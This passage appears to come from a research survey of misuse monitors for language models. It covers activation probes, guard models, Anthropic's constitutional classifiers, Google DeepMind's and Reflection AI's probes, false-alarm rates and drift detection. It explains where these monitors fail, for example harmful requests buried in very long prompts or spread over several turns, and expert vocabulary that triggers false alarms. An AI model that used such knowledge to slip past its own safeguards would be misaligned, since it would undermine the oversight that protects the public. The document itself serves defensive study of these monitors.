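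Guan and colleagues also compared probes with text-based detectors, but they trained the probes on many kinds of harm together and didn't test any detector on each hazard separately. On complete responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for the guard model Qwen3Guard. With thresholds set to target a 5% false-positive rate, that probe flagged 19.0% of safe responses and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%, though only 51 safe responses were available for setting the thresholds. The probes' advantage was that they needed less extra computation. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much as one of the other probes.

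### Directions that encode something else

A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without representing harm. The clearest demonstration is *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory forum report by Maruyama and Pace. They computed harm directions for seven categories from saved copies of Olmo 3 7B at 39 points in its training. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 even at the start, when the model's weights were random and it couldn't have learned what harm is. A model with random weights still has different internal states for different words, so a direction can pick up the vocabulary of the harmful prompts.

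When a language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at the early training checkpoints but was high by the end of training, so the finished model had information beyond individual words. The direction could still have relied on sentence structure or format, since all the harmless prompts came from Alpaca.

The relationships between categories may also be partly superficial. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs had similar directions throughout training, while privacy had a different one. The same pattern appeared before training, when it could only have come from the prompts. Similarity between two harm directions is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept unless that similarity is absent in an untrained network. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the categories have a general component but never merge into a single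 direction.

Matched pairs remove some surface cues, but not all. In the examples that Park and colleagues published, the harmful request often contains a word such as "illegal", "stolen" or "virus", and its harmless counterpart doesn't. An average over such pairs could partly represent alarming words. Pairs like Schwarz's are a harder test when both requests contain the alarming words.

Even if a model has a general harm signal, a trained detector needn't use it. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the internal states and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so at least two perpendicular directions separated the same prompts almost equally well. Training on those prompts does little to favor a direction that represents harm over one that represents format. Fomin's shortcut features and Schwarz's results on matched pairs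 both suggest that detectors often rely on the easier cue.

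## Training changes meant to reduce reliance on keywords

Detectors tend to learn whichever cue is easiest, so researchers have tried to change training so that a single word is not enough to trigger them. Fomin's seven fixes mostly reweighted the training data or hid its source, and none helped much. The methods below instead change how a probe adds up evidence, which parts of a conversation are labelled, which harmless examples are used in training, or what a guard model predicts.

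### From the highest window to the top eight

A probe that monitors an answer while the model is writing it has to score every token, but its training labels usually apply to whole exchanges, so training needs a rule for combining thousands of token scores into one. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that the usual rules encourage keyword detection because the highest token scores dominate the combined score. If one technical term is enough to classify a harmful exchange correctly, training does little to make the probe use the rest of the text.

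Their starting point is the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It gives token t a score zₜ, a weighted sum of the model's internal states in which positive values indicate harm, and then averages the last 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

During training, each window's weight grows exponentially with its score. If one window scores 6 and eleven others score −2, the first gets 99.6% of the weight. Kramár and colleagues' probe uses only the highest-scoring window.

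He and colleagues average the eight highest windows instead:

exchange score = (sum of the eight highest z̄ₜ) / 8

For harmless exchanges, they add a penalty for uneven scores:

penalty = Σ pₜ (z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ / 2), which gives high-scoring windows more weight, and μ is the average window score under the same weights. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus 0.01 times the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful exchanges because evidence of harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

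Suppose two conversations have twelve windows each:

| Conversation | Window scores | Highest window | Average of top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one alarming term | one at 6, eleven at −2 | 6 | −1 |
| Harmful throughout | eight at 2, four at −2 | 2 | 2 |

If only the highest window counts, the harmless conversation looks more harmful than the harmful one. Averaging the top eight reverses the order. The harmless conversation's penalty is about 11.8, which adds 0.12 to a classification loss of 0.31. A harmless conversation with all twelve windows at −1 would have the same average and no penalty, so training also lowers the spike.

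The real windows overlap, unlike those in this example, with each starting one token after the last. A single token with an extreme score raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it by the same amount, and the eight highest-scoring windows can all contain that token. Even eight consecutive windows span only 23 tokens, about a sentence. The rule therefore requires much less sustained evidence than the example suggests, and it isn't entirely clear why it works as well as it does.

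### Results in biology, chemistry and high-stakes conversations

AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. He and colleagues mainly report a version that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so that the low rates that matter in practice count for more. Guessing scores about 2 out of 100. These are the averages over each domain's test sets, with the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* as the baseline:

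| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, baseline → new | Qwen3 8B, baseline → new | Gemma 2 9B, baseline → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.35 → 82.15 | 60.87 → 80.47 | 70.53 → 84.62 |
| Chemistry | 78.93 → 81.68 | 73.45 → 76.22 | 76.41 → 78.14 |
| Generic high-stakes | 65.94 → 66.50 | 65.68 → 67.22 | 68.19 → 67.86 |

The paper's summary gives somewhat different gains, including 7.9 points for Qwen in chemistry, but these averages follow from its detailed results.

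The headline result is a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, for Llama in biology. This figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because the paper reports it alongside a 16.80% gain that is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35 (the relative gain would be 25.7%). Ordinary AUROC barely reflected the improvement, rising from 97.40 to 98.21.

Most of the gain in biology came from the new average, which raised Llama's score to 78.83 before the penalty added another 3.3 points. In chemistry, Llama's total gain was 2.75 points, about as large as the variation between training runs. The choice of internal states mattered more in chemistry. Probes usually read the running total that each layer of a model passes to the next. Reading the output of each layer's feed-forward part instead, which processes every token separately, raised the chemistry scores by 6.6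 to 12 points. In biology, the outputs of the attention part, which moves information between tokens, worked best for two of the three models. A developer moving to a new hazard therefore can't tell in advance which internal states to use.

On the generic data, taken from McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations, an older probe that learns how much weight to give each token did better on average for all three models. According to He and colleagues, this is because "high-stakes" is loosely defined and the texts are short, at about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 in the other domains.

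Each domain had its own probe, so none of these results measures transfer between hazards, such as whether a probe trained on biology would catch misuse in chemistry.

### How much topic still matters

The biology average combines two different tests. Llama's new probe scored 96.00 when the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations, but 68.29 when the harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology. The second test is closer to the problem the method is supposed to solve. The method helped there too, since the next-best probe scored 53.53.

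The chemistry tests allow a cleaner comparison because He and colleagues tested the same harmful requests against two sets of harmless requests from real users, one about chemistry and one about other subjects. If the new training made a probe less dependent on topic, the gap between its scores on the two tests should shrink.

| Model | Baseline: other topics | Baseline: chemistry | Gap | New: other topics | New: chemistry | Gap |
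|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 83.72 | 63.88 | 19.8 | 87.63 | 68.00 | 19.6 |
| Qwen | 80.49 | 61.70 | 18.8 | 86.84 | 69.92 | 16.9 |
| Gemma | 88.68 | 72.44 | 16.2 | 89.14 | 76.82 | 12.3 |

The gap shrank by four points for Gemma and hardly at all for Llama. The new probes were better at both tasks, but harmless chemistry remained much harder for them than other harmless subjects.

He and colleagues also built a test of 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, that contain alarming biological terms. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on it than on the ordinary biology tests. On this test, the new method improved standard AUROC by 1.53 points for Llama and 2.66 for Qwen. These gains are larger than those on the ordinary tests, as expected if the method reduces reliance on keywords, but one of the older probes still did better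 than the new method.

The probes don't depend on exact words. Training on English alone lowered the new probe's AUROC in other languages only from 99.74 to 99.66, and an older probe did about as well. The new probe also worked, without retraining, on re-encoded text once the model had learned to read it, so it responds to something the model extracts from the text rather than to the spelling of particular words. The probes could still depend on topic, because translating a conversation about anthrax doesn't change its topic.

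The failures that He and colleagues report fit this reading. Performance still deteriorates in long, harmless conversations between experts, where technical terms are frequent enough to keep the scores high throughout. In the example above, such a conversation could easily have eight windows scoring 2, the same as the harmful one. Averaging helps prevent a false alarm when a novelist mentions Ebola once, but not when a virologist discusses it for an hour. Most of the probes also flagged people asking for advice on a computer game about spreading a disease.

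### Labelling the harmful part

A developer can avoid much of the reliance on keywords by labelling the harmful parts of a conversation. For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a team at Reflection AI used a language model to divide conversations into requests, actions and explanations and label each one. The training set had over a million labelled pieces.

The team then trained otherwise identical probes on the two kinds of label. It scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting only false-positive rates up to 10%. The probe trained on labels for pieces of conversations scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, while the one trained on labels for whole conversations scored 0.641. The first probe was slightly worse at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.947 against 0.958.

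A probe can therefore be very good at recognising harmful conversations but poor at finding the harm in them. Some of the cues it uses must be spread over the conversation, such as the subject or the user's style, and these cues may not transfer. Labelling the pieces reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The final probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless pieces in conversations that also contained harm, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless ones. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, since many of the flagged pieces looked harmful when the team inspected them.

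Better labels apply only to the hazard they describe. The team expects that extending its probe to biological weapons will take separate training data, policies and evaluations.

### Harmless examples that look harmful

The most direct way to reduce a detector's reliance on keywords is to include those keywords in harmless training examples too. Kramár and colleagues used short cybersecurity requests that superficially resemble attacks, as well as longer synthetic conversations about security.

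*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that applies this idea at scale. Its training data contain 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful prompts, each of which keeps the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but replaces the misuse with a legitimate purpose. Matched pairs can still contain surface cues, as Schwarz's did, so the paper's claim that the model has only intent left to learn from is too strong. These twins use only nine kinds of legitimate purpose, and the typical phrasing of each could become a new cue.

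He et al. argue that adding more harmless examples from the relevant fields isn't enough. They point out that the training data for *Constitutional Classifiers++* already included a substantial amount of such material, yet false alarms persisted. Their results show that a different training rule can do better with the same data. But they didn't vary the amount or source of the harmless examples, so their results don't rule out that better examples would help.

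*PIDS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing this, for prompt-injection detectors. It added 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data and retrained two detectors. This eliminated false alarms on similar, template-like prompts, but not on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. The detectors had apparently learned what the added prompts looked like, and so still relied on surface cues. The study also tried smaller sets of 100 to 300 added prompts, to check that the size of the set wasn't the reason. But even 419 is a small number, and a more varied set might have worked better.

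Training data can also need harmful examples that lack the usual surface cues. Kale and Vishwanath added both clean twins and versions of the attacks without their usual formatting, so that formatting alone no longer predicted the label.

*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a similar method of training on pairs, which did better than standard probes on same-vocabulary pairs in a small pilot study. The paper also reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. They take this as evidence that the probes count keywords. However, a probe that had only lost its keywords would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the harmful prompts nearly always ranked below the harmless ones, so removing the words probably did more than take information away.

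### Stating the intent before the label

A developer can train a detector to state the user's intent before judging it. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 prompts that were hard to label for a classifier they had trained for this purpose. For each prompt, annotators wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and judged whether it was harmful. The researchers then trained guard models to produce both the sentence and the judgment.

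In the most successful version, the guard model writes some reasoning, an intent and a label, and training rewards it according to the result. An answer with the wrong label earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward depends partly on how well the stated intent matches the annotator's, as judged by another language model. The F1 scores below, converted to a 100-point scale, are for Llama 3.1 8B on benchmarks from other sources:

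| Benchmark | Before training | Reward for the label only | Reward for label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 76.2 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 90.4 | 95.8 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| ToxicChat | 51.6 | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 76.1 | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| Average | 74.9 | 81.8 | 83.6 |

The middle column is the right comparison, because that model also had to state an intent but wasn't rewarded for getting it right. Rewarding the intent helped most on XSTest, which has harmless prompts containing alarming words, and on ToxicChat, which has prompts from real chatbot users. A keyword detector should have the most trouble on these two benchmarks, so the improvement probably isn't just a general one. Scores were slightly lower on WildGuardTest and AEGIS2.0.

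A detector can identify a user's intent correctly and still mislabel the prompt. Ferrao and colleagues examined 71 harmless ToxicChat prompts that a simpler version of their model had wrongly flagged and the best version had not. In six of them, the two versions described the user's goal in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels. Alarming words apparently still determined the simpler version's label in those cases.

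Intent is also hard to annotate. When several people labelled the same prompts, they agreed only moderately on harm, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). All the training prompts came from WildGuardMix, and the researchers didn't leave any hazard out of training, so these results show transfer between datasets but aren't evidence of transfer between hazards.

### One case in several formats

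*UniGuard* addresses format instead of vocabulary. It used a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as longer conversations, as logs of an AI agent's actions and as logs of several agents working together. The rewrites and the original prompts and answers made up 8,482 training examples.

The guard model represents each example as a list of numbers. Alongside the ordinary classification loss, training uses a contrastive loss, which is lower when versions of the same case with the same label are close together. For example i and another version p of the same case, the loss is

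−log( exp(sᵢₚ / 0.07) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ / 0.07) )

where s is the similarity of two representations and the sum runs over the examples in the batch that i is compared with. If example i has a similarity of 0.8 with its other version and 0.5 with a single unrelated example, the fraction is already about 0.99 and the loss is close to zero.

After training, an example's nearest neighbour was another version of the same case 43.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the original guard model and 18.1% for training without the contrastive loss. The average F1 on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies rose from 23.6 to 68.7. Training on the rewritten cases without the contrastive loss or a third loss that adjusts the model's confidence raised it to 55.7, so about 32 of the 45 points came from seeing more formats.

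The contrastive loss gives no particular reason to expect transfer between hazards. It pushes a harmful fraud request away from every other case, whether that case is a harmful chemistry request or a harmless request. Only the classification loss encourages the model to find what the two kinds of harmful request have in common. The researchers do not claim robustness to new safety domains. When they added training data from one of the policy benchmarks, F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark and by less than half a point on the other two.

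### A test for intent

Most of these results are what one would expect if the detectors still relied on vocabulary, but in a less brittle way. The probe from He and colleagues reacts less strongly to a single keyword than before, but still struggles when there are many. The intent rewards from Ferrao and colleagues are the best candidate for teaching a detector to use more than vocabulary, because they improved results on prompts where the words are misleading.

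A better test would vary vocabulary and intent separately. Experts could write several versions of each conversation, all the same length, and researchers could compare how often a detector flags each version before and after a training change.

| Version | If training teaches intent | If it only makes vocabulary less brittle |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, one alarming term | Rarely flagged | Rarely flagged |
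| Harmless, technical terms throughout | Rarely flagged | Often flagged |
| Harmful, technical terms throughout | Usually flagged | Usually flagged |
| Harmful, in everyday language | Usually flagged | Often missed |

The first and third rows can't distinguish the two explanations, and these are the two cases that He and colleagues' training rule targets. Their failures on expert conversations belong in the second row and favour the vocabulary explanation. The fourth row is the most informative because a detector has to use the action or the purpose when there are no technical terms.

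The test should include a hazard that is missing from the training data. Otherwise, a detector could pass by learning separately which terms are innocent for each hazard in that data.

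## What deployed misuse monitors show

Companies that serve AI models to the public can run their detectors on real traffic, which most researchers can't. The published accounts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI show how developers cover a new hazard, and how much performance a detector can lose when the hazard stays the same but something else changes. They don't report how a detector for one misuse hazard performs on another without being changed.

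### Rules that generate training data

To train a detector, Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sets out permitted and restricted kinds of content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give examples from the one for chemical weapons. Restricted content includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The rules become a detector like this:

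1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another prompt to a language model filters out any refusals among the results.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and reformats the examples, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.
4. The developers add machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards, and harmless material from contractors.
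5. They fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers. The second updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

Step 3 should make the detector less dependent on particular words. Step 1 should also help, because the same model writes both the harmful and harmless examples, so its style doesn't indicate the label. But the contractors' material is all harmless, so the detector could still learn to use its style as a cue for harmlessness.

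Sharma and colleagues first trained classifiers using a constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For a later experiment on chemical weapons, they wrote a new constitution, generated new data and trained new classifiers. The procedure worked with the new constitution, but they didn't report whether the old classifiers would have worked too. That would have been an easy test of transfer, since the first constitution already covered chemical weapons.

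The new classifiers transferred to unfamiliar wording within their hazard domain. The system with classifiers blocked 95% of attempts to evade the safeguards, including attempts in styles missing from training, while the same model without them blocked 14%.

### False alarms on real traffic

The share of real traffic that these systems refused fell enormously between versions:

| System | Hazards covered | Real traffic refused |
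|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | about 44% |
| Improved classifiers | CBRN | about 1.74% |
| Improved classifiers | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Later version of the same two-classifier design | CBRN | 0.073% |
| Final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | CBRN | 0.050% |

The prototype's false-alarm rate was high because its makers prioritised catching attacks. For the improved version, they greatly extended the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used more varied training examples. They made these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one helped. Because the rate fell 25-fold for the same hazards, one system's false-alarm rate is poor evidence of how hard a hazard is to recognise.

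The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 random conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues add that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Keyword-driven false alarms would be expected to produce this pattern, which is hard to see in the overall rate because few people ask about chemistry.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a shadow deployment of its final system, which scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without interfering. An activation probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned language model. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges scored above the final threshold, or 0.05% of all traffic. The paper compares this rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the later version of the old design, at 0.073%, is a fairer comparison.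 The largest improvement over that version was a reduction of more than 96% in compute.

Anthropic set the thresholds of two of its monitor designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%. These thresholds carried over much better than the ones tested on unfamiliar datasets in earlier sections, probably because WildChat, like Anthropic's traffic, comes from real users.

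The other question is whether the second stage of a chain repeats the first stage's mistakes. In Anthropic's tests on attempts to obtain CBRN information, the probe's scores agreed less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a language model also caught more attacks than either did alone. These results don't show whether both stages would wrongly flag the same virologist, but the probe alone did flag more harmless science requests than the language-model classifiers did.

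### Misses leave no record

A refusal rate on real traffic includes correct refusals as well as false positives, but misuse is so rare that the rate is usually close to the false-positive rate. The larger problem is that the refusal rate doesn't measure how much misuse goes undetected.

Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. One detector catches 90 of them and flags 410 harmless requests. Another catches 10 and flags 490 harmless ones. The developer records the same flag rate for both, 0.05% of traffic, although the first detector misses 10 harmful requests and the second misses 90. The missed requests are among the 999,500 that were not flagged, which nobody had reason to examine. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged requests would contain about one miss from the first detector and nine from the second.

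Developers therefore estimate their catch rates on test sets, which contain only the kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of or found. A detector that has learned the vocabulary of those cases can score well on the tests and have a low refusal rate in deployment. Neither number changes if the detector misses misuse that is worded differently.

### The Gemini probes on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cybersecurity misuse in short prompts. The probes failed to transfer to long prompts that placed harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories, even though the hazard and its vocabulary stayed the same. The long harmless prompts in the same tests averaged over 900,000 tokens.

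| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Probe that learns how much each token counts (attention probe) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched after training to use only the highest token scores | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Selected redesign | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
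| Attention probe that also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

An example helps explain the first row. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is about −0.999, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt even though the harmful tokens score as high as before.

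Using only the highest score avoids this, but it causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. The third row shows roughly this effect.

The selected redesign is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one:

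prompt score = maxₜ ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ )

where vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens ending at t. A short harmful passage can still raise the score however long the prompt is, but a single stray token has less influence than it would alone. The probe needed no long training examples. Adding them to the attention probe's training worked slightly better for long attacks, at 22 times the training cost.

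Prompt length is easy to overlook when testing transfer between hazards. If a developer had moved the averaging probe from cybersecurity to a hazard where people paste in long documents, the probe would have missed almost all misuse, and the developer might have blamed the difference in vocabulary. Studies of transfer should therefore use test prompts of similar length across hazards.

After the redesign, the selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, even though the training data included such attacks. No design was best on all the test sets.

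Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to transfer to other hazards, but cybersecurity is the only misuse hazard they tested. Their other datasets were academic, with training and test data of the same kind. The ordinary attention probe did very well on those, so the redesign seems to matter mainly when the test data differ from the training data. The findings they expect to transfer are about how to build probes, so even if they are right, a developer would still have to train a new probe for chemistry.

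### Reflection AI's probe in different settings

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's language model. At each token, the probe updates a running summary of the conversation, so its score also depends on earlier messages. It was trained on about a million labelled pieces from 52,387 conversations, and 233,735 of those pieces were harmful.

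The team set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test data, compared with 72.7% for an LLM judge based on Kimi K3. It also flagged more of the harmless pieces (10.83%, against 7.21% for the judge), so the gap in detection overstates its lead. The probe's main advantage is in locating harm within a session, since the two were nearly level at deciding whether a session contained any harm (94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for the judge).

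The same setting gave different results on different data:

| Test data | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Sessions from deployment | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Isolated requests from an outside benchmark | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| Ordinary coding sessions from an outside dataset | none included | 0.56% |

The difference between the first two rows is larger at a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of harmful sessions from deployment. The training set contained both kinds, so unseen data doesn't explain the gap. Real conversations were harder for the probe to classify, even with the hazard and the policy held constant. A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have overestimated how well the probe works on real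 ones.

The isolated requests differ in format from the probe's training data, which consisted of sessions with a median length of 18,600 tokens. The probe had caught 94.7% of the harmful requests within such sessions. On isolated requests, its AUROC over all thresholds was still slightly higher than those of three LLM judges (0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957). But the judges scored higher when the measure included only false-positive rates up to 10% (0.877 to 0.893 against the probe's 0.867).

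These differences are small, and the smallest is within the margin of error, but the probe had been much better than the same judges at finding harmful parts of long sessions. Its lead evidently depended at least as much on a familiar format as on being better at recognizing cybersecurity misuse.

All of these tests on Reflection AI's own sessions are also a little too easy, because the team left out pieces on which the labelling model gave inconsistent answers. Those pieces are likely to be the borderline cases that a deployed detector gets wrong most often.

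Performance was still improving when the training set reached a million examples. If that is typical, covering another hazard well could take a very large new dataset. The team expects biological weapons to need their own data, policy and tests. It also hopes to build a probe that accepts a description of what to detect, so that a new policy wouldn't require a new probe. LatchBio's results with written biosecurity policies suggest that such a probe will be harder to build for specialist hazards.

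OpenAI also uses probes, which Makelov and colleagues described in November 2026. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, OpenAI's design passes each internal state through a small neural network, combines the tokens using learned weights and a decay, and learns from one label per turn. Reflection AI tested a probe with similar weighting on its own data. That probe was much worse than Reflection AI's preferred design at locating harm (0.786 against 0.884 on the same scale) but close to it at recognising harmful sessions (0.930 against 0.950). Because the test didn't reproduce OpenAI's system, it is weak evidence of how well that system works.

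### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Each field has its own classifiers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question, including ones about symptoms and laboratory results. This was deliberate, although it resembles an extreme case of keyword detection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release the model to users in other fields without waiting for a more precise classifier. It judged that the model could substantially help someone developing a biological weapon, so it accepted many false alarms. Some of the refusals in the biology benchmark by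 Wintermute and colleagues may likewise reflect a provider's caution more than a detector's mistakes.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85%. Most everyday health and educational questions now go through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

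Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from ambiguous ones. But the company also changed which kinds of requests it blocks, and the 85% figure combines the two effects. A detector no better at distinguishing biology requests could produce the same drop by allowing more of them. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and ambiguous research, but did not publish how much of this research the classifier misses.

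On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei also used the announcement to delay the company's latest frontier model by six weeks, and said he could extend the delay if safety and security progress by January is unsatisfactory.

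Anthropic's pause on releasing its next model suggests that the company doesn't expect its current filters to be good enough for more capable models. The filters might miss misuse, raise too many false alarms or fail to cover new abilities, and only the last of these has much to do with transfer. Outside pressure may also have played a part, since the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

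### Why each hazard gets its own classifier

Separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity don't establish that detectors transfer poorly between hazards, though they are consistent with it, since a developer could use one detector everywhere if it transferred well. Developers have other reasons to build separate classifiers, and some of these would apply even if a detector transferred perfectly.

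Errors don't cost the same in every field. If a detector outputs the probability p that a request is harmful, a developer who wants to minimise the expected cost should flag the request when

p > A / (A + M)

where A is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss in cybersecurity is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%. If a miss in biology is 10,000 times as bad, it is about 0.01%. However, a single detector could use a different threshold for each field as long as something else identified the field. Unequal costs explain separate thresholds better than separate detectors.

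A stronger reason is that policies differ between domains. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for Fable 5.1 allow people to look for vulnerabilities in source code, while its biology rules for Fable 5 block molecular design, even though almost everyone doing it has good intentions. A detector that had learned general signs of malicious planning would let most of those biologists through and fail to enforce the rule. When a policy restricts a subject, a classifier is partly right to rely on that subject's vocabulary. Such a classifier would probably transfer badly to fraud, but this wouldn't show that harmful requests have nothing in common across hazards.

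Separate classifiers also let a developer relax one restriction at a time. Anthropic's verification programme gives life scientists more permissive safeguards for biology. With a single score for all harm, it would be difficult to do this without also loosening the safeguards against cyberattacks.

Combining hazards saves little money when the detectors are probes, because an extra probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Language-model classifiers cost more to run, which gives developers a reason to combine hazards. Anthropic, for example, put four kinds of weapon under one CBRN constitution. The resulting classifier was trained on all four, so it isn't an example of transfer.

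The existence of separate classifiers is only weak evidence of poor transfer because it has so many other explanations. Suppose developers would build them with 95% probability if transfer were poor and 70% probability if it were good. Someone who initially thought poor and good transfer equally likely should then put the probability of poor transfer at only 58%.

Measuring transfer directly would be much more informative, and a company with classifiers for both biology and cybersecurity already has most of what it needs. It could run each classifier on harmful test requests and harmless expert requests from the other field. The harmful requests would have to show a plan to hurt someone, because a cybersecurity classifier isn't meant to flag an ordinary virology question that only the biology policy restricts.

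## How drift is noticed and how often detectors need retraining

A misuse detector can get worse after release even if nobody changes it, because people start asking for new things or asking for familiar things in new words. A developer who has correct labels for a steady sample of traffic can notice this mostly by watching the error rate. But labels for misuse are usually late or missing, so developers also have to rely on weaker signs.

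### Watching the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, describe a simple rule for cases where the correct label arrives soon after each prediction. They call it the drift detection method, or DDM. After i predictions, p is the share that were wrong, and its standard deviation, which measures how much p varies by chance, is

s = √( p(1 − p) / i )

The method stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. It gives a warning when p + s reaches pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ and signals drift at pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ.

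If a detector gets 50 of its first 1,000 labelled requests wrong, its error rate p is 5% and the standard deviation s of that rate is about 0.69%. If p + s has never been lower, the warning level is 6.38% and the drift level is 7.07%. If the traffic then changes and the detector gets 10% of new requests wrong, p + s reaches the warning level after about 160 more requests and the drift level after about 390, on average. The developer then trains a new detector on the roughly 230 requests since the warning. If p + s falls again before reaching the drift level, the warning counts as a false alarm.

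Discarding old examples can make a model much more accurate. In a test on Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on all past data got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong. One trained on only the 3,836 most recent examples, which DDM selected, got 10.4% wrong. Discarding old examples is riskier for misuse detectors, because harmful examples are scarce and an old kind of misuse can come back.

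DDM also reacts more slowly the longer a detector has been stable, because p averages over the whole period. If the detector had handled 10,000 requests at 5% error instead of 1,000, DDM would need about 960 new requests at 10% error to signal drift. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN, which avoids this by keeping a window of recent results. ADWIN splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the difference is too large to be chance, it drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

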